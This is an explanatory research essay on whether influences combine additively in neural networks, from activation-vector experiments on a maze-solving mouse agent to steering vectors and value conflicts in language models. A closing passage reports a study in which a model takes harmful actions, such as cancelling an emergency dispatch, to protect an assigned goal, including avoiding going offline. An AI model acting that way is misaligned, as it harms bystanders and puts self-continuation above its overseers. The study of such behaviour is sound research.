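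This version doesn't include straight-line distances, so it can't explain why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more. A slightly richer version, in which cheese is worth more the nearer it is to the corner and the agent discounts by steps, accounts for the two best-supported coefficients with one fixed utility function. The cheese's location is a property of the outcome, and gates that depend only on the outcome reduce to a single objective. Only the doubtful third distance depends on the mouse's current position in a way that discounting can't explain.

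The team doubted that any simple utility function would fit well but did not rule one out, and data from one square per maze can't show whether one does. Under the equation above, every step along the route to the cheese makes the cheese more attractive relative to the corner, so an agent with fixed values never turns back. An agent that responds to straight-line distance might turn back if a winding route first took it away from the cheese. Comparing the network's preferred actions at successive squares along such routes would distinguish the two.

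### The cheese vector

To intervene inside the network, the team computed an activation vector for cheese. They took two pictures of the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, one with the cheese and one without. They passed both through the network and recorded the activations about halfway through, at a layer with 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. The cheese vector is the first set of numbers minus the second. Whenever the mouse was in that maze, they added $\alpha$ times this vector to the activations at the same layer and let the rest of the network run as usual:

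$$A'(c, x) = A(c, x) + \alpha\,\big[A(c, x_0) - A(\varnothing, x_0)\big]$$

$A(c,x)$ stands for the activations with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, $x_0$ is the starting square, and $\varnothing$ means no cheese. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 subtracts the vector.

Subtraction lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, a difference of about 4.9 in log-odds. The typical change within one maze could differ, since the median maze before the intervention need not be the median maze after it. The probability of heading for the corner rose substantially, while the probabilities of other actions, such as standing still or going back, hardly changed. The probability of stepping towards the cheese increased noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

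As a control, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the vector's entries. This made the mouse move incoherently, whereas it still found its way to the corner when the cheese vector was subtracted. So not every disturbance of that size has the same effect. A stricter control would subtract the difference in activations between two pictures that differ in something else, such as the position of a wall, because random numbers may produce activations unlike any that a maze can cause.

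Adding the vector had almost no effect. If the log-odds changed in proportion to $\alpha$, adding it should have raised them by the same 4.9, taking the median probability from 0.81 to 0.998. A probability of 0.81 has limited room to rise, but an increase of that size would have been easy to see.

A sum of gated contributions can still explain the asymmetry if the gate levels off. Suppose the cheese influence adds 5.4 to the log-odds at full strength, its gate is a sigmoid with an affinity of 3, and the vector changes the affinity by 6. The gate starts at 0.95. Subtracting the vector reduces the gate to 0.05 and lowers the log-odds by 4.9. Adding the vector increases the gate to almost 1, which raises the log-odds by only 0.26 and the probability from 0.81 to 0.85. The failure of the added vector is therefore evidence against an influence that grows in proportion to the vector, but it doesn't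 settle whether separate influences add.

### The top-right vector

In a follow-up post, Turner reported a second vector, for the corner. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, had noticed that the mouse was drawn more strongly to the corner when the highest square it could reach was closer to the extreme top right of the picture. Turner therefore edited a copy of a maze to open a path to that extreme corner, ran the network on both versions with the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place, and subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. (The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction, contradicting its own caption.) This was the first construction Turner tried after an earlier search had failed, and Turner had given it a 30% chance of working.

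Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. A larger coefficient strengthened the effect in some mazes and made little difference in others, but too large a coefficient produced nonsense. The effect was usually weaker in small mazes. A vector from one maze often worked in another with quite different walls, although in one such case the mouse tended to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner.

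Subtracting the vector had little effect, the reverse of the asymmetry for cheese. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, part of a real effect could be hidden in mazes where the corner path is already unlikely. If the mouse takes the cheese path 81% of the time, it takes the corner path at most 19% of the time, and a fall from 19% to 1% looks modest on a chart although it changes the log-odds by more than 3. But in mazes that start with a high probability for the corner, subtraction should have lowered it visibly.

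### Both vectors at once

When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the extreme top-right corner. Turner described the effects as "roughly additive". Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors did not interfere destructively, and in the heading of their appendix on the result, they claim only that such vectors "sometimes" do not interfere.

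The evidence for this consists of pictures of individual mazes. An arrow on each square shows the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. These plots show where the mouse would go, but they discard much of the information needed to test additivity. For example, a missing arrow might mean that the mouse stands still or that it is equally likely to go left and right.

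The two interventions are also poorly suited to distinguishing rules of combination, because both push the mouse the same way. Suppose the mouse takes the cheese path with probability 0.81 and the corner path otherwise. Subtracting the cheese vector lowers the log-odds of the cheese path by 4.9, and adding the top-right vector lowers them by 3. The probability of the cheese path would fall to 0.002 if the effects add and to 0.03 if only the stronger intervention counts, but the arrows would look nearly the same in both cases.

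Reversing one of the vectors would set them against each other, but the reversed vectors have almost no effect. The vectors may also appear to compose partly because they act in different places. The cheese vector mainly changes the mouse's behavior near the cheese, while the top-right vector matters a good deal on the last stretch to the corner, where the unmodified mouse tends to stop short. Both interventions can therefore succeed without conflicting at any single decision.

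### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector changes thousands of activations at once. To narrow down which ones mattered, the team inspected the 128 channels by eye and found 11 whose positive activations moved with the cheese. They tested these channels by resampling, or replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, resampling from a maze with cheese in the same place should leave behaviour unchanged, even if the walls are very different.

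In 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the donor's cheese was somewhere else, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly transmit the cheese's position, but not only that. A measure that averages over every square of 30 mazes shows a smaller contrast:

| Average change in action probabilities | Cheese in same place | Cheese in a random place |
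|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The team found these figures weaker than their hypothesis implied. The 0.88% should have been close to zero, but it was higher than the figure for channels they had made no claim about. They suspected they had picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind. Averaging over squares also dilutes a strong effect at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

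The team could also give the network a false cheese position. Cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6 in channel 55, one of the 11 channels. When they set a single activation there to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to a target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the target worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. In line with this, setting channel 55 to zero weakened the pursuit of cheese only slightly.

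The false position worked well when it was near the route to the top-right corner and poorly when it was far from it. Similarly, real cheese attracts the mouse more when it is near the corner. This suggests that later layers set how much the cheese counts, and that the 11 channels feed into the cheese influence rather than gate it. The cheese vector acts at the same layer as these channels, so it too probably intervenes before most of the gating.

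### Motivation, perception or weighting

Two results count against the team's first guess, that the cheese vector represented a general motivation to get cheese. If it did, adding the vector should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly, but it didn't. The vector should also have worked wherever the cheese was, but a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

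Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network. On this reading, the vector represents "there is cheese at this spot", so it has to match the cheese's location, and adding it only repeats information already in the network's input. In two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture, but in a third it did not.

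The design of the network guarantees part of this result. At the starting square, the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture, so the cancellation is also exact elsewhere if the starting square and the mouse's present position are both far enough from the cheese that no activation depends on both the mouse and the cheese. At closer range, exact cancellation is not guaranteed, because a spot in the middle of the picture can affect 100 of the 256 activations in a channel. The maze where hiding and subtracting differed is only 5 by 5 squares, so the mouse is never far from the cheese there.

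The perception reading is less certain for the top-right vector. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that the vector makes the network see an open path to the extreme corner, since the two pictures differed in that way. Subtracting it would then do nothing in an ordinary maze, which has no such path to hide. Another commenter thought this explained too little, because perceiving a path presumably matters only if it contributes to some tendency to go to the corner, and reducing that tendency should have an effect whether or not a path is there. A third possibility is that the vector acts on a circuit that sets the weights of different heuristics, which would explain why it transfers between mazes with different walls. This would correspond to changing a gate in the additive equation.

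Testing the vector in a maze that already has an open path to the extreme corner would help to decide whether it creates the appearance of a path or raises the corner's priority. If it creates the appearance of a path, adding it should have little effect, and subtracting it should make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. If it raises the corner's priority, adding it should still make the mouse more likely to go there.

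If subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese, then the run with both vectors has no active cheese influence, and the mouse behaves roughly as it would in a maze with no cheese and a clear path to the corner. That run therefore can't test whether the cheese and corner influences add. Both influences are active in the run with the cheese in view and only the top-right vector added.

### How far the influence of cheese reaches

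*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) examined the same network in a 15-by-15 arena without walls. Without cheese, the mouse clearly preferred the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the arena, it had no consistent direction. The corner's influence therefore depends on context too. Adding cheese changed the mouse's preferred moves near the cheese but had little effect farther away.

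The weak effect at a distance might mean that the later layers receive no information about distant cheese. To test this, the team trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether the picture contains cheese. The team hypothesized that probes on late layers would fail when the mouse was far from the cheese. Instead, the probes were perfect at most layers and 90% accurate at the policy head, the final layer that scores the actions. At the layer where the team had added its vectors, a single activation was enough for a probe to detect the cheese.

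Information about the cheese therefore reaches the network's later layers, but at long range it has little effect on behaviour, as would be expected from a context gate. The probes are limited evidence, though, because only the cheese and the mouse vary in an otherwise empty arena, and a probe can detect the cheese from a trace too faint to affect any decision. The 90% at the policy head suggests that the gate's value is often small at a distance but not zero.

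The study also measured how much the activations changed when cheese appeared in the bottom-left corner, with the mouse at different points along the diagonal. In early layers, the change was about the same wherever the mouse was. From the third of the network's three main blocks onwards, the change was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and mostly gone when it was about four squares away diagonally. This is consistent with the evidence from the 11 channels that gating happens late. A probe could predict the distance between mouse and cheese from the activations. It explained 98% of the variation in distance using 10,000 activations at the layer of the vectors, or fewer in the third block.

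The four-square radius may not be general. The regression implies that cheese attracts the mouse least in the bottom-left corner, the farthest point from the top right, so cheese closer to the top right may well attract the mouse from more than four squares away. The arenas were also very different from anything in the network's training, and the study changed no activations, so it did not show that the late layers cause the local behaviour.

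### Predictions made in advance

One of several predictions was Turner's early forecast that the mouse would favour the corner region and look for cheese more strongly there. Before the results were published, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted a list of questions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and invited readers to assign each a probability. The team had recorded its own predictions separately and promised to post them later.

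The readers who gave a figure saw a 60% to 85% chance that the team would find at least two sub-policies in combination, one for cheese and one for the corner. They disagreed much more about whether the network plans for a single objective, which one reader gave 80% and another 0.5%. Three readers saw a 50% to 70% chance that the mouse's success with cheese could be cut by 90% without much damage to its pursuit of the corner. On a slightly different measure, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of the first step toward the cheese by 96% at decision squares.

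One reader expected the mouse to usually go right and to switch to the cheese when within about five squares of it, but this reader had already talked to the team about its results. Others described similar mixtures of local search and a habit of going to the corner. People who thought in terms of simple heuristics made much the same forecasts, so the success of these forecasts does little to support shard theory over a looser picture of the network. Turner made the boldest prediction, that straight-line distance would matter even with the number of steps held constant. This follows less obviously from other views, but it is also the prediction that later analysis left in doubt.

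Turner made a firmer forecast about the other networks, giving an 80% chance that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work in at least 7 of the remaining 14. According to Turner, it worked in every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese. The result was ambiguous for the 2-by-2 network, which rarely does so, and less clean for the 14-by-14 network. In the 6-by-6 network, adding the vector did increase the pursuit of cheese in one maze. The asymmetry may therefore depend on how open the gate already is, as the sigmoid example suggests, rather than on a basic property of activation vectors.

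These networks share a design and a task, so they can't show how common such mixtures are. One critic expected that a stronger learning method, or slightly more varied cheese positions in training, would produce an agent that simply finds cheese. Turner replied that even the network trained with a 15-by-15 cheese region sometimes went to the corner. In the discussion of the predictions, someone who had studied a network for Heist, another game in the same benchmark, reported that some of the predictions also held for that network.

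### Measuring the interaction in logits

None of these results establishes that contributions add on the logit scale. The team added its vectors midway through a network with many nonlinear steps still to come, reported the effects as probabilities, and showed the combination only in pictures. A commenter on Turner's post wrote down the missing test. If $f$ is the output of the later layers and $s$ and $t$ are the coefficients of the cheese and top-right vectors, define

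$$\mathrm{diff}(s,t) = f(A + s\,v_{\text{cheese}} + t\,v_{\text{top-right}}) - f(A)$$

and check whether $\mathrm{diff}(s,t) = \mathrm{diff}(s,0) + \mathrm{diff}(0,t)$. With logits as the output, this is the additive model's condition that the interaction be zero.

The experiment needs four runs at the decision square of each maze. The figures below are invented, and follow the perception reading in treating the unmodified network as the condition with only the cheese influence switched on:

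| Run | Cheese visible | Open path to corner visible | Log-odds, cheese path to corner path | Probability of cheese path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | No | No | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Unmodified | Yes | No | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Subtract cheese vector, add top-right vector | No | Yes | −5.5 | 0.004 |
| Add top-right vector | Yes | Yes | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Here, making the cheese visible adds 5 to the log-odds whether or not the path is visible, so the interaction is zero. If the third run gave a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.004, the interaction would be −2, but the change in probability would barely show on a chart of probabilities.

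This network has 15 outputs for only five actions because Langosco and colleagues used one design for several games. Three outputs mean "left", three mean "right", one each means "up" and "down", and seven mean "stay put". The probability of going right is the sum of three probabilities, so effects that add exactly on the logits need not add in the log-odds of the action. Suppose all three "right" outputs have a logit of 0, one intervention raises the first by 3, and another raises the second by 3, while everything else stays fixed. The log-odds of right against up then show an interaction of about −1.4, even though the effects on the 15 logits add exactly. An experimenter should therefore test the separate outputs as well as the actions.

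The size of the coefficients also matters, because almost any network responds additively to small enough changes. Success with tiny coefficients would therefore not be evidence about shards. At a coefficient of 1, the cheese vector is well outside that range, since subtracting it has a large effect and adding it has almost none, so additivity at that strength would be informative. Testing a grid of coefficients, including fractions of −1 that leave the cheese path with a moderate probability, would show where additivity starts to fail.

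It would also help to test a pair of interventions whose effects should not add. Deleting the cheese from the picture and subtracting the cheese vector should each lower the log-odds by about 5 in a typical maze, but if both merely hide the cheese, doing both should lower them by little more than doing one. If these two effects appeared additive, the test would be measuring something other than separate influences. The experimenter could also replace both vectors with real changes to the maze, removing the cheese and opening the path by hand. If the interaction were similar, it would be less likely to come from the unnatural activations that the vectors create. To set two influences against each other, the experimenter could write a false cheese position into channel 55 while adding the top-right vector.

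The results should appear separately for each maze, because positive and negative interactions could cancel in an average. If the interaction is consistently nonzero, measuring it again after each later layer would show where additivity first fails.

Neither Mini and colleagues nor Turner reports the logits from these four runs, and *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* did not use the vectors. The experiment would take very little work or compute, because the team published its code and maze data and each run is a single pass through a small network.

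## Tests of additive composition in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a softmax over logits. The additive model therefore applies directly, with tokens as the actions and the text so far as the state. A theory also describes when influences on these models should add. Developers commonly train them on a reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this training.

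### Rewards that add over whole answers

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for giving the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Training aims to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The proof in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) rewrites the objective, divided by $\beta$, as a constant minus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when the two policies are equal. If the reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, taking logarithms gives

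$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \sum_i \frac{w_i\, r_i(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The rewards add exactly, as contributions to the log-probability of a whole answer.

The model has to choose tokens, however, and the rewards don't add token by token. The probability of the next token $t$ is the total probability of all the answers that continue with it, so up to a constant its logit is

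$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid x, y_{<t}, t\big]$$

The expectation is over every way the reference model might finish the answer. With two rewards, it is the expectation of a product, which equals the product of the expectations only if $e^{r_1/\beta}$ and $e^{r_2/\beta}$ are uncorrelated. Soft Q-functions fail to add for the same reason.

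For example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin a reply in either of two ways. After the first opening, each reward has a 50% chance of paying $3\beta$ and otherwise pays nothing. After the second opening, neither reward pays. With either reward alone, the optimal log-odds of the first opening are 2.36. With both rewards, they depend on which endings go together:

| Endings after the first opening | Log-odds with both rewards | Interaction |
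|---|---|---|
| Each ending earns exactly one reward | 3.00 | −1.71 |
| The two rewards are independent | 4.71 | 0 |
| Half the endings earn both rewards, half earn neither | 5.31 | +0.60 |

A test that asks for an answer of one token avoids this complication, because nothing comes after the choice.

### Adding the outputs of separate models

Developers can also combine influences while the model is writing. Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, DExperts, in 2021. They trained one small model on text with a wanted property and another on text with the opposite property, then added the difference between their logits to those of a larger model:

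$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

Suppose the large model gives a rude word a logit 1 higher than a polite one, the expert gives it a logit 1 lower, and the anti-expert gives it a logit 2 higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined difference is $1 + (-1 - 2) = -2$, so the polite word becomes more likely. Where the expert and the anti-expert agree, their difference is zero and the large model's logits are unchanged. The method therefore has something like a context gate, although $\alpha$ is constant. The subtraction also cancels what the two small models share, such as grammar, so it isn't counted twice.

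*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* combines models trained from the same reference model, each on a different reward. If each model $p_i$ is optimal for its own reward and the weights sum to 1, the optimal policy for the weighted reward is proportional to $\prod_i p_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$. This is the logarithmic pool that Lee, Kondor and Ngo use to describe agents within a network. The formula is exact for whole answers, but multiplying and renormalising the probabilities at every token can give the wrong distribution. In the first row of the table, this token-level method with equal weights would give the first opening log-odds of 2.36, but the correct value for the average reward is 1.50.

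*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) instead adds preferences as terms in the objective that determines each token's probability. One term might favour staying close to the original model, and another spreading probability over more tokens. The terms' gradients add, but the resulting changes in the logits generally don't, because each gradient depends on the distribution that all the terms produce together.

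In all these methods, a designer chose the rule for combining influences. Their success can show that addition is a good way to control text, but it is weak evidence about how influences combine inside a single network, because the separate models did not have to share one.

### Features that are already active

Drori proposed using sparse autoencoders to find shards in training updates, but they are more commonly used to split a network's activations into features, each a direction that is active on only some inputs. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) used such features to test additivity in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets of them and recorded a logit or the difference between two logits, such as those for the correct and incorrect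 forms of a verb. They fitted a sum with one term per feature to the results from 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others.

Across six behaviours in the three models, the sum left a median of between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variance unexplained. Because these features were already contributing to the output, this is better evidence about how a network itself works than results from adding something from outside. But a substantial interaction can leave only a small share of the variance unexplained. For example, if two influences each raise a logit by 1 alone but raise it by only 1.5 together, the best additive fit still explains 95% of the variance over the four conditions. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour.

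Ma and colleagues also replaced the 16 features with random blends that covered the same directions and had the same total. The blends had larger interactions in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%. The mouse's choices at one fork can't be used to distinguish its cheese and corner influences from a blended pair. But when an experimenter can remove each candidate part separately, the description with the smaller interactions is simpler in a measurable way. That description need not involve shards, since a feature for verb agreement isn't a motivation.

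Interactions were usually larger when Ma and colleagues intervened earlier in the network. For copying a name in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24. The random blends showed a similar decline, so part of this trend comes from having less computation left after a late layer. Halving the size of each removal also brought the effects closer to additive in eight of nine cases, as one would expect of almost any network.

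Ma and colleagues added 16 published steering directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in 1,024 different combinations, and measured the share of 1,400 exam questions it answered correctly. An additive fit did much worse here, leaving 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and a fit with pairwise terms still left 39%. However, an answer changes only when one option's logit overtakes another's, so accuracy could show strong interactions even if the logits added exactly.

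### Adding several vectors

Researchers who add several activation vectors usually want to know whether every intended trait appears, which is a different question from whether the effects add. Suppose one vector raises a measure of formality by 2 and lowers a measure of friendliness by 1, while a second lowers formality by 1 and raises friendliness by 2. If the two together raise both measures by 1, their effects are exactly additive, but researchers would call this interference because each trait is weaker than it would be with its own vector alone.

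Much of the reported interference could come from vectors that point in overlapping or opposing directions, even if their effects are additive. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 at one layer between vectors for concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic writing. If the vectors in each pair are equally long, adding the expert vector reduces the push along the concise vector by 45%, while adding the empathetic vector increases the push along the casual vector by 46%. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if two trait vectors point in opposing directions, no rescaling of the second allows both traits to succeed.

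Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, note that one earlier team mostly failed when it combined several vectors into a single injection, while another successfully combined two constraints by adding the vectors at different layers. Kang and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A vector for the language of the answer and another for brevity could take effect together if each was added at the layer where it worked best, but the combination was less reliable when the vectors overlapped more. They scored whether both traits appeared in a relevant answer, so their results don't measure the interaction between the vectors' effects.

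Vectors that are nearly orthogonal can still affect the same behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits, including autonomy and persistence. No two had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed others. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a small cosine is weak evidence that two vectors affect behaviour independently. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), making vectors orthogonal before adding them didn't eliminate interference either. Warmth and sycophancy separated poorly, probably because some of the example texts displayed both.

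*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of adding six nearly orthogonal directions at once. Five of the six measures moved as predicted in a 30-billion-parameter model, four in a 235-billion-parameter model, and three in Llama-4-Scout, which is the number expected by chance. These counts reflect only the direction of each effect, not its size.

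One comparison in *PERSONA* (2026) tests whether the sizes of two effects add. A vector for inventiveness raised a model's carelessness score from 2.8 to 3.5, and a vector for nervousness raised it from 2.8 to 10.5. Adding both effects to the baseline predicts a score of 11.2, which matches the score measured with both vectors applied. This is only one case, and because one of the effects was close to zero, many other rules would have predicted nearly the same score.

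### Applying a vector only in some contexts

A constant vector acts on every token, whether or not it suits the situation. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, a gate that adds a behaviour vector, such as one for refusing a request, only when the network's activations match a condition vector closely enough. *GAPS* (2026) contrasts this on–off gate with DSAS, whose graded gate is the output of a probe, and proposes a separate gate for each neuron. With separate gates, context can change the direction of the added vector as well as its strength, so the vector no longer makes the fixed contribution that the simplest additive model assumes.

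Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept the direction $d$ fixed and learned its strength as a linear function of the activations $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (c \cdot h + b)\, d$$

The researchers tested this method, CLAS, on 11 tasks in four models, using 10 examples per task to learn the gate. On average, CLAS beat constant steering in every model, for each of three ways of finding the steering direction. DSAS, whose gate also varies with context, did no better than constant steering, so such a gate isn't enough by itself. Some of CLAS's advantage may come from its ability to set a different strength at each layer, since constant steering used one strength throughout. The CLAS gate can also be negative, and in one example the same vector made one part of an answer more positive and another part more negative.

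Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, applied such gates to pairs of vectors, one for the language of the answer and one for a behaviour such as humour or formality. The scores below average 126 pairs in nine models. They run from 0 to 100 and are high only if both attributes appear and, where it applies, the answer is relevant:

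| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one active but fixed | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Instructions in the prompt, no vectors | 72.4 |

When separately trained gates are used together, each gate reads activations that the other vector has already changed at earlier layers. The interventions at each layer are summed, but their strengths depend on one another, a problem that the additive equation does not show. Training the gates together lets them adjust to this, but it also gives them examples that display both attributes, which could explain part of the improvement. If shards behave similarly, those that were often active together during training should combine more smoothly than those that have not been active together before.

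Gates also reduced the damage that steering did to general knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors.

These experiments show that context-gated contributions are a good way to control a language model from outside, but not that the model combines its own motivations this way. The experimenter chooses the directions and the gates, and may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. A network could respond additively to two inserted vectors even if, in normal use, one of its learned influences switches the other off before either reaches the layer where the vectors were inserted.

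### Conflicts that a prompt creates

Prompts can activate influences without changing the network. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, then asked for film recommendations. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, a weighted sum of the activation changes each cue produced alone reproduced much of the combined change, with an average error of about 35% of the combined change's length. The two cues together shifted the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts.

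That shortfall is hard to interpret, because Yan and colleagues measured how far the film descriptions moved from those in a neutral conversation. Suppose any change of wording moves them by 0.1 and each cue adds another 0.1. Either cue alone then gives 0.2 and both together give 0.3, which is 25% less than the sum of 0.4, even though the cues' own effects add exactly. Their comparisons of stereotyped content come closer to testing additivity. In Llama-3-8B, hints that the user was Black rather than white raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 0.26 when other hints suggested a woman, but by 0.10 when they suggested a man. Few such interactions were statistically reliable across the five models.

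Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts between ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. They gave each value a number, called its loading. To predict which of two values a response would favour, they multiplied the difference between the values' loadings by one coordinate of the network's activations. On pairs of values left out when fitting the loadings, the method ranked a response that broke the stated priority above one that kept it 69% to 81% of the time, averaged within each of five models, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along directions found in this way shifted its responses towards the intended value in all eight pairs tested.

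The method worked best on conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and less well on conflicts between two protective values, such as privacy and fairness. Allowing a second coordinate helped little. The models may therefore have one broad contrast between doing what the user wants and protecting someone, and distinguish less clearly among the protective values. Che and Wu say they did not test whether probabilities add.

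The closest test is by Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could protect only by doing something harmful, and asked it to choose with a single letter. The 14 goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and the 18 harms from leaking a meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch. For each of the 252 combinations, they recorded the difference between the logits of the two letters, averaged over ten wordings. They also had the model compare goals with each other and harms with each other, which gave a measure of each goal's importance and each harm's severity.

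| Model of the log-odds | Numbers fitted | Variance explained in held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 2 | 23% |
| Severity of the harm | 2 | 30% |
| Both, added together | 3 | 56% |
| Separate effect for every goal and every harm, added together | 31 | 81% |
| The same, with one multiplicative interaction | 63 | 89% |

Addition explains most of the variation, even when the importance and severity scores come from questions that never set a goal against a harm. But the last row shows that the effects don't add exactly, because a goal's effect depends partly on which harm it would require. The additive fit with separate effects leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, more than Ma and colleagues usually found for features at late layers, so interactions could be sizeable in particular cases.

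For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager embedded the same choice in a fictional scenario. If $d$ is the log-odds of choosing harm under the short prompt, the fitted log-odds in the scenario were $-7.53 + 1.10\,d$. The scenario acted more like a third contribution that strongly favoured refusal than like a gate that weakened both the goal and the harm, which would have made the slope much less than 1. However, the order of the conflicts also changed considerably (rank correlation 0.69).

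Single-letter choices can also be a poor guide to what a model does as an agent. After the letter for harm, the model made the harmful tool call 98% of the time, compared with 3% after the letter for refusal. But when it had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal.

The prompt assigned the goals in this experiment, and a single planner that weighed importance against severity would produce the same pattern. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether two conflicting values that a model acquired in training, rather than from the prompt, add on the logit scale. Such a test would need four versions of each request, in which, for example, honesty, privacy, both or neither bears on a one-token answer. It would also need many requests, because rewording a request to bring in one value can easily change how much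 the other matters.
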